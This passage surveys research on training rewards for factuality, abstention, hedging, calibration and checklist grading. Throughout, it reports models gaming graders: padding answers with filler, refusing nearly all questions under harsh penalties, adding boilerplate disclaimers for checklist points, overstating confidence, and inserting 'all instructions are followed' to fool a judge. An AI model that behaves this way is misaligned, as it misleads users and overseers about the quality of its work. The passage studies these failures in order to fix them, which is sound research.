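In October 2026 Amatya and colleagues published an independent reproduction of five methods for making models more factual, including Meta's. They used the same base model and fine-tuning data as the Meta researchers, but trained for 400 steps, about a tenth as many as the original, and adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

| | Original study | Reproduction |
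|---|---|---|
| Precision, biographies | 25.9% to 47.1% | 35.8% to 36.9% |
| Precision, general instructions | 60.2% to 79.7% | 61.9% to 64.7% |
| Supported claims, biographies | 10.3 to 14.8 | 12.1 to 10.9 |
| Supported claims, general instructions | 30.7 to 36.9 | 20.0 to 18.1 |

The reward barely rose during this training, so the result is better evidence of what a tenth of the training does than of what the full method does. The model began losing detail before reinforcement learning. After supervised fine-tuning alone, it made fewer supported claims than the original model, as in the Meta experiment, and reinforcement learning changed little. The reproduction does not show the recovery of detail that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues achieved with longer training.

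Adding the relevance bonus, which the first run had left out by mistake, made no measurable difference. The judge preferred the model's answer in about a third of cases, so the bonus added only 0.03 to an average reward near 0.3. The answers that scored highest tended to contain more true but irrelevant claims, which Amatya and colleagues call filler. This confirms that the reward gave the model an incentive to pad, but not that the model learned to do so. Filler appeared in 36% of its biographies, at the low end of the 36% to 46% range for methods that wrote full answers. These percentages are probably too high, because two of the authors checked the model that labelled relevance and found it was right about only 55% of the claims it marked irrelevant.

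On a shared set of tests, none of the five methods was substantially more factual than the original model. Judged by precision alone, a method called FAITH would rank first on biographies, but its answers averaged three words, compared with 274 for the original model. FAITH was fine-tuned on short answers to quiz questions, so a penalty for errors did not cause the brevity.

### Paying a model to admit ignorance

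When an answer is either right or wrong, the credit for "I don't know" determines how confident a model must be for answering to earn more on average than declining. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) varied this credit while training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on factual questions accompanied by search results. A right answer always earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1. If declining earns *a* points, answering has the higher expected reward when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + *a*)/2, the threshold in the second column.

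| Reward for "I don't know" | Confidence needed | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (same as an error) | 0% | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

Before training, the model answered 48.8% of questions correctly and 43.5% incorrectly, and declined 7.7%. When training penalized "I don't know" as much as a wrong answer, the model almost stopped saying it. On difficult questions that almost no trained model could answer, this version guessed nearly every time, while the version trained with a score of zero for declining declined 84.5% of them. The first version learned to guess during training, which removed some of the original model's willingness to decline.

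The table also shows how many right answers were lost as caution increased. Raising the credit for declining from −0.5 to 0 removed 7.5 points of wrong answers and 1.1 points of right ones, so about 13% of the withdrawn answers had been right. Raising it again to +0.5 removed 3.6 points of wrong answers and 6.1 points of right ones, so most of the withdrawn answers (63%) had been right. The threshold rule predicts 50% to 75% for the second increase, because answers with that chance of being right are no longer worth giving. It predicts 25% to 50% for the first, which is higher than the observed 13%, so the fit isn't perfect.

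High penalties can make a model stop answering most questions. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems. When it answered, it was right 70.1% of the time. A right answer earned one point, "I don't know" earned zero, and a wrong answer lost a fixed penalty. At that accuracy, answering every problem scores worse on average than answering none once the penalty exceeds 2.34. With a penalty of about 3, which Kalai and colleagues propose for a confidence target of 75%, the only run kept answering. With a penalty of about 9, which they propose for a target of 90%, both runs ended up answering no more than a fifth of the problems.

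At a penalty of 9, the model learned to decline problems in general, including ones it could solve. If it could have recognised the problems it was most likely to get right, it would presumably have kept answering those. At a penalty of 3, which was also past the threshold, the model may have kept answering because it got better at the problems before it would have stopped attempting them. Bottman and Oblomkov found evidence in logic puzzles that the outcome depends on which happens first, but they ran no control for this on the mathematics problems.

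In those puzzles, the model had to decide whether a statement followed from given facts and rules. It received a fixed reward for asserting that the statement followed, without a valid proof, and a larger one for correctly demonstrating that it didn't. When the second reward was too low, the model came to assert that nearly every statement followed. Yet a simple classifier trained on its internal activations before reinforcement learning could still separate the statements that followed from those that didn't, so the model had kept the relevant information even though its answers no longer reflected it.

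The same reward can also lead to opposite behavior. In KnowRL, another method that Amatya and colleagues reproduced, a right answer earns 2, a refusal earns 1, and an error loses 1, so answering has a higher expected reward than refusing when the chance of being right exceeds two thirds. Four training runs ended with the model refusing 97% to 100% of the time. A fifth, which combined supervised fine-tuning beforehand with a lower learning rate, ended with the model refusing 0.2% of the time. In the model that KnowRL's developers released, the accuracy score hid a shift toward refusal. On 500 short questions, the model's refusals rose from 10.2% to 93.0% and its right answers fell from nine to two, but its reported accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7% because the calculation leaves out refusals.

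Some researchers adjust the reward as training proceeds. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) deals with agents that search for information over several steps, for which refusing is much easier than searching. It bases the reward for refusing on the model's estimated chance of success on each question, and lowers that reward when the model refuses too often. This may prevent the model from learning to refuse nearly everything, but it requires a good estimate of what the model can do.

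Another approach trains a separate selector to decide which of the model's answers to release. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), reinforcement learning did not consistently improve Qwen3-14B's choices about when to answer. A selector did better than a filter based on the model's own confidence. On one set of questions, it raised the share answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. On another set, it still scored below a system that always abstains.

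What a model learns about declining may also depend on the prompt. Wang and colleagues trained a model on prompts, half of which told it to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When they removed that instruction from all the test questions, the model never identified an unanswerable one as such. Cautious answers on a benchmark that invites abstention may therefore be a poor guide to how the model behaves without that invitation.

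### How often current models guess

Leading models differ widely in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model doesn't get right and measures the share it answers wrongly, so declining to answer lowers the rate. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reports 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

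Rewards could produce differences of this size. On the same measure, the four versions that Wei and colleagues trained from a single model would score about 99%, 64%, 45% and 32%, in order of increasing credit for declining. But the commercial models also differ in their training data, their fine-tuning examples and how they respond to the test's instructions, so their figures don't show what caused the differences. A low rate also doesn't show good judgement by itself, because it leaves out the questions a model declined but would have answered correctly.

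## How each kind of grading treats expressions of doubt

A model that isn't sure of a claim can state it flatly, decline to answer, or make the claim and say how unsure it is. Whether expressing doubt raises the reward often has little to do with whether the doubt is justified.

Suppose someone asks whether magnesium supplements help with migraines, and a claim that they do has a 60% chance of passing a fact-check. A model could word its answer in three ways:

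- "Magnesium reduces the number of migraines."
- "Magnesium may reduce the number of migraines, but the evidence is mixed."
- "Magnesium reduces the number of migraines. This is not medical advice, so please consult a doctor."

The second answer expresses warranted doubt, because the reader learns from it which claim to be careful about and why. The third answer's disclaimer would fit almost any medical answer, so it gives no information about this claim. Hedging is defensive if it protects the score without helping the reader judge what to believe.

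The table gives the expected score of each answer. The fact-checkers award one point for a true claim, deduct three for a false one and ignore the remark about mixed evidence. The overall marks are invented.

| Grader | Flat claim | Warranted doubt | Blanket disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checker that skips hedged claims | −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Fact-checker that keeps "may" in the claim | −0.6 | +0.8 | −0.6 |
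| Fact-checker that removes "may" | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Checklist, +1 for advising a doctor's visit | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Rule against qualification, −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Overall judge who values candour, out of 10 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Overall judge who likes confidence, out of 10 | 8 | 6 | 5 |

The score of +0.8 assumes that the weaker claim, that magnesium *may* help, has a 95% chance of passing.

### How fact-checkers handle a hedge

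How a hedge affects a fact-checking program's score depends on how the program extracts claims. *VERISCORE* (2024) introduced the program behind Meta's reward, which extracts only verifiable claims, and criticizes two earlier programs for extracting everything. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) gives the program's final score as the harmonic mean of precision and recall, with recall measured against a typical number of supported claims for the subject. A statement that the program doesn't extract counts towards neither precision nor recall.

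Suppose an answer makes ten claims, seven of them true, and recall is measured against a typical count of ten supported claims. Precision and recall are both 70%, so the final score is 0.70. If the model hedges the three false claims and the extractor skips them, precision rises to 100% and the score to 0.82. Deleting the false claims would raise the score by the same amount, but hedging leaves them in the answer, where a reader may still believe them.

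This incentive isn't always harmful. Under the scoring in the magnesium example, a model does best to hedge only the claims that fall below the 75% threshold, so its hedges would mark the less reliable claims. Under pure deduction or the all-or-nothing rule, however, stating a claim flatly can never raise the score. The model can hedge everything without losing points, and readers then can't use its hedges to identify the less reliable claims.

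Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, require extracted claims to be true whenever the original text is true. Turning "may reduce" into "reduces" would break that requirement. Their program, Claimify, also sets aside any sentence whose ambiguity the context can't resolve, even if part of the sentence is clear. This is sensible in a fact-checker, which shouldn't judge a claim the writer may not have made, but in a reward it would exempt ambiguous sentences from checking. Even people need practice to identify checkable sentences. Agreement among the study's three annotators rose from 0.44 in the first practice round to 0.72 in the final one, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

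*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses an extractor instructed to copy each claim exactly as written, however implausible. The extractor would presumably keep a "may" in the claim, so the checker would judge the weaker statement. This is the most generous treatment in the table, because a hedge would then earn points rather than just avoid losing them.

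### Hedging in trained image descriptions

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL to write detailed image descriptions. A judge compares each description with one by Google's Gemini 3 Pro, lists the differences, checks them against the image and counts errors by severity. A vague description could score well because little in it contradicts the image, so the method includes two safeguards against this.

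First, the judge counts a hedge as an error if the image clearly supports a definite statement, so "possibly a dog" is acceptable for a blurred shape but not for an obvious dog. Second, a program counts phrases such as "possibly" and "might be". If their number exceeds an allowance that grows with the text's length, the program multiplies the reward by e^(−c × excess). With c at 0.1, three phrases too many would cut the reward by 26%. This penalty applies whether or not the doubt is justified.

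The trained model used 1.75 hedging phrases per 100 words without the phrase penalty and 0.89 with it. The judge's rule applied in both cases, so it evidently left some hedging that the penalty could remove. But both figures come from trained models, so they don't show that counting errors made the model hedge more than it did before training.

The hedges that the penalty removed don't seem to have expressed much real doubt. If they had, the model trained with the penalty should have made more false claims or left out more facts. False claims per description were 1.60 without the penalty and 1.52 with it, and missing facts were 0.76 and 0.80. With only 160 test images, differences this small could be noise.

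### Disclaimers that earn checklist points

On a checklist, a disclaimer can earn points directly. In the medical checklists that Mahmoud and colleagues used for training, safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider before taking any action, carried 8.4% of the weight. Answers earned 25.6% of that weight before training and 60.4% after, the largest increase for any type of item.

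The average safety rating from judges who hadn't seen the checklists fell slightly during training, from 5.76 to 5.61 out of 7, even though their instructions mentioned appropriate caveats and missing warnings. Mahmoud and colleagues note that boilerplate can satisfy such items. The answers also became less accurate during training, so the rating might have fallen further without the disclaimers. On HealthBench questions, the safety rating barely changed, from 5.11 to 5.14.

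In the same study, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same question from successive stages of training, which gives a rough test of whether the disclaimers reflected doubt. Answers that satisfied more of the disclaimer items tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.42) and to make more claims (0.33), but the share of false claims was hardly any higher (0.03). If the disclaimers had signalled unreliable content, we would expect more of them in answers where a larger share of the claims were false.

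A checklist can also reward warranted doubt, as some HealthBench criteria do. An item that requires mentioning the mixed evidence on magnesium would give a point to the second answer and none to the third. But the item's author would have to know beforehand which claims are doubtful.

*CARE* (2026) has a language model revise checklists to close loopholes. Its instructions advise against asking whether an answer avoids "unnecessary" disclaimers, because that word is too vague to judge. They suggest naming the unwanted pattern instead, such as unsolicited moral warnings unrelated to the task. A criterion that narrow would not penalize the remark about mixed evidence. It probably would not penalize the advice to see a doctor either, since that is at least related to a question about migraines.

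### A rule against qualification in Kimi K2

The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its model Kimi K2 with a much broader rule, which prohibited disclaimers and hedging phrases such as "I might be wrong". According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the model itself acted as a critic for open-ended tasks. It compared answers in pairs and ranked them by core criteria, such as clarity, and by prescriptive rules meant to prevent reward hacking. The report lists two prescriptive rules, which forbid opening with praise for the user and explaining why the answer is good, and includes the ban on hedging among the prescriptive rules in a passage on limitations. Another criterion was that the model should give a single, well-defined answer when the user expects a choice.

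The developers acknowledge that such phrases can express real humility. They warn that their criteria may favour confident answers even on ambiguous questions, and that the model may "occasionally overstate certainty" as a result. They did not measure this effect. The critic could also weigh most of the rules against its own preferences, so a hedge didn't necessarily lower an answer's ranking.

When the grader also counts errors, a ban on hedging can teach the model to leave out uncertain claims instead of stating them more boldly. In the magnesium example, the flat claim has an expected score of −0.6, and the hedged claim, if the fact-checker skips it, scores −1 because of the ban. Leaving out magnesium scores zero. More generally, if a hedged claim earns no points, any penalty for hedging makes it score lower than leaving the claim out. The reader would then lose a possibly useful suggestion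 along with its warning.

Kimi K2's training used both the critic and a judge that looks for factual claims the context doesn't support. However, the Kimi K2 report describes them for different kinds of task and doesn't say whether the model became more reticent.

### Overall judges and confident wording

Holistic grading can teach a model to express more doubt or less. InstructGPT's hedging on simple questions may have come partly from instructions that told raters to reward humility. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) includes "overly cautious responses" among its examples of reward hacking with a learned reward model. In one, the model says it can't give advice on self-harm, then recommends exercise and sleep. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common the behaviour is.

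Damani and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models whose confidence had matched their accuracy became overconfident after reinforcement learning. Those findings concern reinforcement learning in general, so they can't be attributed to holistic grading alone.

Telling an overall judge to penalize needless hedging doesn't necessarily make the model bolder. *ClaimDiff-RL* gave two overall judges that instruction for comparison, and also told them to penalize false claims more than omissions. Training on their scores made the model's descriptions much shorter and caused them to omit more facts.

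None of these experiments isolates a preference for assertive wording. That would require pairs of answers that make the same claims, some true and some false, with different degrees of confidence. A judge who preferred the more confident version even when the claim was false would be rewarding overconfidence.

A judge's preference for confident wording also does more harm the less able the judge is to check the facts. Suppose a judge adds one mark for confident wording, and takes off four marks for a false claim stated confidently but only one for a hedged false claim. If the claim is 60% likely to be true and the judge notices every error, hedging scores 0.2 marks higher on average. If the judge notices only half the errors, the confident version scores 0.4 marks higher.

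### Grading the confidence itself

A more direct remedy is to grade the model's stated confidence. Damani and colleagues give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, then subtract the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong).

Suppose an answer is 60% likely to be right. If the model states 60% confidence, its reward is 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 when the answer is right and −0.6² = −0.36 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.36. If it states 100% confidence, its reward is 1 when right and −1 when wrong, for an average of 0.20. Stating 30% confidence gives an average of 0.27. Overstating and understating confidence both lower the expected reward, and they lower it equally when the stated confidence is equally far from 60%.

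The reward needs the point for correctness. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) includes a comparison model trained on the Brier term alone. Under that reward, a certainly wrong answer given with full uncertainty scores as well as a certainly right answer given with none. The scoring formula matters too. If Damani and colleagues had used the logarithmic score, which also favours honest confidence, the 60% answer would earn an average of −0.07, and the model would earn more, zero, by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

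Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each with several paragraphs of text. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason for doubt. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. Discrimination is the chance that a right answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, and 0.5 is chance level.

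| Measure | Original model | Trained on correctness | Trained on correctness and Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, HotpotQA | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error, HotpotQA | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Discrimination, HotpotQA | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy, six other sets | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error, six other sets | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Discrimination, six other sets | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

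The model trained only on correctness got 37% of the HotpotQA questions wrong and had a calibration error of 0.37. On the other sets it got 46% wrong and had a calibration error of 0.46. The calibration error matches the error rate in both cases, as one would expect from a model that claims to be certain of every answer. Adding the Brier score removed most of this overconfidence with little or no loss of accuracy.

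A model can have a low calibration error even if it can't tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong. A model that is right 62% of the time would have no calibration error if it gave 62% confidence on every answer, which is like attaching the same disclaimer to all of them. Its average Brier score would be about 0.24. The trained model's was 0.21, so most of the improvement from 0.37 could have come from lowering its confidence on every answer. The discrimination of 0.69 shows that the model also learned to distinguish its better answers from its worse ones, but far from perfectly.

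The improvement came mainly from the reward, not from asking the model to reflect. When Damani and colleagues prompted the model rewarded only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier score had an error of only 0.09 even when told to skip that analysis.

The calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. The model also sometimes gave contradictory answers to the same question in different attempts, with confidences that added up to more than 100%. Calibration may be even harder on longer tasks. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) asked AI agents how likely they were to have succeeded at a task they had finished. A Gemini model's average estimate was 77%, but it succeeded in only 22% of cases. Estimates tended to be most accurate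 when the agents were asked to look for bugs in their work. Under the reward of Damani and colleagues, an agent with a 22% success rate would average −0.25 if it always said 77%, compared with +0.05 if it always said 22%.

Applying this reward to an essay would require a numerical confidence for every claim, or an agreed way of turning words like "may" into probabilities. It would also encourage padding, because an honestly hedged claim has an expected reward of p², so every added claim would raise the expected total. Deducting a fixed amount per claim would prevent this. If the deduction were 0.25, a claim would raise the expected score only if it was more than 50% likely to be true.

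## Why answers grow longer under checklists and under overall judgement

A fact-checker that credits every true claim rewards a model for adding facts that are unlikely to be wrong. Graders that don't check claims one by one can also make answers longer. A checklist rewards each listed item and barely penalizes anything else in the answer. An overall judge may give a longer answer a higher score even when it is no better.

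### Sixteen criteria for a one-sentence answer

RubricHub, a large collection of automatically generated rubrics, includes a training prompt about the typical age range for nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation that small children get. One sentence would be enough to say that it usually happens between ages one and four, most often at two or three. The rubric, which *Rubric Dropout* reprints, has 16 criteria. Besides the age range, it requires a separate section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, and two medical synonyms for the condition, each used at least twice.

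Two of the criteria require the answer to stay on topic and to state the age range briefly. A long answer can meet both, because a short opening sentence is enough to state the range briefly. The one-sentence answer would fail most of the other criteria. RubricHub's medical rubrics contain about 30 criteria on average and as many as 67.

### Separating the judge's errors from gaps in the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues trained models on RubricHub's lists and asked why the scores rose. Part of the gain could come from the judge's errors, and part could come from gaps in the rubric, which a better judge wouldn't fix.

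They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. In each field, they did one run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. Three stronger models that were not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the results as a panel.

To measure judge error, the panel applied the training judge's rubrics to the same answers. At every 25th training step, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria the training judge had newly credited and calculated what share, by weight, all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so late in training most of the new points were undeserved. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

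Answers also grew more when the weaker judge graded them. In medicine, they grew to 4.1 times their original length under GPT-4o-mini and 2.8 times under GPT-OSS-120B. In science, the figures were 2.4 and 1.6. The rubrics were the same within each pair of runs, so the rubrics alone can't account for all the growth. Perhaps a longer answer has more chances to earn undeserved credit from a judge that accepts loose matches.

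To look for gaps in the rubric, the panel compared the trained model's answers with the original model's, both with and without the rubric. In the medical run with the stronger training judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. The table shows the panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

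| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. Only completeness improved, and the rubrics mostly rewarded completeness. Presence criteria made up 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that answers met (by weight) rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. After weighting, the gain on presence criteria added about 13.4 points to the score out of 100, and the decline on absence criteria subtracted less than 0.2.

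Gains were largest on the least demanding criteria. They were 23.4 points on criteria that only required the answer to mention a topic, 18.1 on those that required a list of items, 12.5 on those that required a specific statement, and 2.9 on those that required the judge to verify correctness.

### How far the medical result goes

When the panel worked without the rubric, its instructions favoured conciseness. The panel had to rate conciseness before giving an overall mark, and to score a response that listed many items but got several wrong below a shorter, accurate one. That is sensible for medical advice, but judges without these instructions might have preferred the longer answers more often.

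The correctness scale also penalizes long answers, because it counts errors, not their share of all claims. One or two wrong claims earn a 5, three or four earn a 3, and five or more earn a 1. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more presence criteria tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false claims (0.20), but the share of false claims was no higher (−0.01). The drop in correctness may therefore come largely from the model making more claims, each about as likely to be false as before. Readers of the longer answers would still see more false claims.

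On HealthBench questions, the same model lengthened its answers less, from 2,067 characters to 3,444. Its overall rating without a rubric fell only from 4.64 to 4.41, and by majority vote the panel preferred the original model in about 57% of the cases that produced a clear winner both with and without the rubric. The smaller growth in length may explain why these verdicts were milder. HealthBench's more balanced rubric can't explain it, because the panel didn't see that rubric when it gave them.

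Mahmoud and colleagues stress that their evidence linking presence criteria to padding is correlational. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), while the number of absence criteria met had almost no correlation with length (−0.01). They did not retrain a model with different weights to see whether its answers stayed short, and they ran each configuration only once. A stricter test would train on the same lists, change only how the verdicts combine into a score, and compare the results at equal length.

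### Dropping criteria at random

In its main experiments, *Rubric Dropout* used the same kind of training on Qwen3-8B, with RubricHub as the dataset and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also graded the model's answers to questions from other benchmarks. On the medical questions, both judges' scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On the science questions, the stronger judge's score had fallen more than 21 points from its peak by step 600.

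The widening gap between the two judges' curves suggests that the model was learning what this particular judge would accept. If the judge had only scored answers too high by a fixed amount, its curve would have run parallel to the stronger judge's.

The proposed remedy is to leave out a random part of each rubric at every training step. All answers to a prompt are scored on the same reduced list, so their scores remain comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion then works only some of the time.

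Suppose one answer beats its rival by six points on a single criterion, and another beats its rival by one point on each of six criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, both leads average three points. But the first lead is always either six or zero (standard deviation 3), while the second is usually between two and four (standard deviation about 1.2). Dropout therefore makes the reward noisier for the answer that depends on one criterion. *Rubric Dropout* offers this argument as motivation and doesn't claim to have established the mechanism.

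The table gives the stronger judge's scores for Qwen3-8B. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Share of criteria dropped | Medical, peak | Medical, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout reduced the decline but didn't prevent it. Even the best late score was below the peak that ordinary training reached, so a developer who can occasionally have a stronger judge check the model would do at least as well by stopping ordinary training at its peak. Dropping 60% of the criteria on the medical prompts gave a slightly worse late score than dropping none, possibly because the remaining criteria no longer covered what mattered.

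The medical gains could also be chance. Two runs of the smaller Qwen3-4B on medical prompts, both with half the criteria dropped, scored 26.2% and 23.1% late in training, against 23.2% with no criteria dropped. The seven-point gain in science is less likely to be chance.

Many rubrics contain several criteria that reward the same thing. If three criteria are near-copies and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out only 12.5% of the time. Otherwise, at least one still rewards the same trick. A variant that groups similar criteria and drops them together raised the 8B model's late score by a further 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science.

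There is less reason to expect dropout to stop padding. Late in ordinary science training, every answer hit the length limit, and many consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. *Rubric Dropout* found more varied wording with dropout but doesn't report how long those answers were. An answer that touches on 25 of 30 checklist items has a broad lead, like the second answer in the example, and keeps it when half the items are dropped. The stronger judge wouldn't reveal this kind of padding either, since it also grades against a checklist.

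### Early evidence that overall judgements favour length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested how much of the improvement from training on overall preferences came from longer answers alone. They used PPO, a forerunner of GRPO, to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences. Answers grew longer on all three sets. On WebGPT, a set of general questions, they grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words).

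They then sorted the answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. If the model had learned to write better answers of the same length, rewards would have risen within the bins. Such improvement accounted for only 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on a set of conversations, and 53% on technical questions, where the original answers were already close to the length limit.

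In another experiment, Singhal and colleagues dropped the reward model and rewarded answers only for coming close to a target length. Simulated human raters preferred the resulting WebGPT answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% after normal training. The raters were responding to more than length. Picking the longest of eight answers from the original model gave even longer answers (141 tokens against 118) but won only 48% of the time. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive filler, so the model had to reach the target by being more descriptive.

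AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares a model's answers with a baseline's, also favoured longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a statistical correction for this. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), a regression predicts the judge's preference from the instruction, the model and the difference in length, and the corrected win rate removes the part due to length. The correction raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers, from 0.93 to 0.98.

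The correction did not fully remove the effect of length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) asked one model for answers of different lengths, and the model's corrected win rate ranged from 23% to 29%. Some of that difference may be deserved, because a very short answer can leave out something useful.

### How strongly judges of 2026 favour length

Whether judges prefer a longer answer depends largely on what the extra text adds. *Judging the Judges* (2026) padded answers with filler and showed five judges both versions. Three preferred the padded version, with scores of 0.24 to 0.44, where zero means no preference. GPT-4o was almost neutral (−0.04), and Claude slightly preferred the shorter version (−0.12). When the judges compared a complete answer with a truncated copy of it, all five chose the complete one at least 88% of the time.

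*Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) found that filler did not raise marks in a system that uses a language model to mark short written responses. One kind of meaningless text increased the average length from 54 words to 107 and lowered the average mark from 3.11 to 2.82. Rephrasing the question's scenario barely changed the mark. Added text raised the mark only when it contained new information.

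Broader surveys disagree about whether language-model judges still favour longer answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured a length bias of less than 0.011 in each of 21 judges, about a tenth of the style and length effects reported around 2023, but warns that the figure may not hold for other tasks or rubrics. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) still found a bias towards wordiness in all five 2026 language-model judges it tested, although their bias based on an answer's position had almost disappeared.

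Some learned reward models now tend to choose concise answers over wordy ones, at least in mathematics. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on choosing between correct and incorrect solutions to school maths problems. The older DeBERTa model chose correctly 83.7% of the time when the correct solution was the wordy one, and 49.5% when it was the concise one. For a newer model based on Llama, the figures were 56.2% and 81.2%.

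The largest recent association between length and score comes from medicine. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared answers to the same question graded by the same judge. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on one set of questions and scored 0.59 points more on a rubric. In six-turn conversations, the difference in rank was 3.00 places. As with school essays, the longer answers may simply have been better.

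*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) tried to separate the effect of length from that of content. When judges used a rubric, longer answers to the same question scored higher, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. But answers from a model that wrote about 520 characters averaged 0.868, while those from a model that wrote about 230 averaged 0.875. The paper concludes that the judges rewarded the number of criteria an answer covered, not its length. Because the two models differed, some bias towards length could have been hidden if the model that wrote less was more able. Still, if the conclusion is right, giving a judge a checklist removes the reward for empty words but still rewards mentioning one more item.

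Even a tiny bias towards length can affect training. GRPO divides by the spread of scores in each group, so if four answers are equally good but one gets a 7.1 for its length and the others get a 7, the longer one is reinforced as strongly as if it had scored a 10. Differences in quality usually outweigh such a small preference, but they don't consistently favour short answers, so the preference for length can accumulate over many groups.

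In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO training for chat quality doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on the Arena-Hard benchmark, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. A version that rescaled the rewards to discourage needless length ended at 1,178 tokens and raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8. That gain was comparable to or larger than the gain from ordinary training, so the extra tokens evidently weren't needed for the improvement.

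### Adding criteria against padding

The most direct way to fix a checklist is to add the criteria it lacks. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions, using a checklist for each prompt. Early in the project, the model began to add sentences such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the judge into giving credit. They then added two criteria to every checklist, requiring that the answer be free of odd artifacts such as long self-evaluations and that its last sentence not be cut off.

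They report that the problem disappeared with these criteria, and that the model went back to artifacts or overlong answers when they removed the criteria. They judged this by reading examples and give no figures for length, so the result shows that a criterion can suppress a habit somebody has noticed and described, but not that the remaining text was free of padding.

The two added criteria were also unusually powerful, because an answer earned its point only by meeting every criterion on the list. In an additive list of 30 equal criteria, one against padding would be worth a thirtieth of the score, and a padded answer that failed it but met three more of the others would still score higher than an unpadded one. He and colleagues compared the all-or-nothing reward with one based on the share of criteria met. The all-or-nothing reward led to a score of 58.1% on their benchmark, against 53.6%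 for the other, but the benchmark counts only answers that meet every criterion.

### Updating the criteria during training

In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) add criteria during training, so nobody has to foresee the model's habits. For each prompt, a language model compares eight pairs of answers, each with one from the current policy and one from an earlier version, and turns the differences it considers important into about eight new criteria. They argue that the training signal can differ from the ideal one by at most an amount proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria, so adding those criteria brings the two closer.

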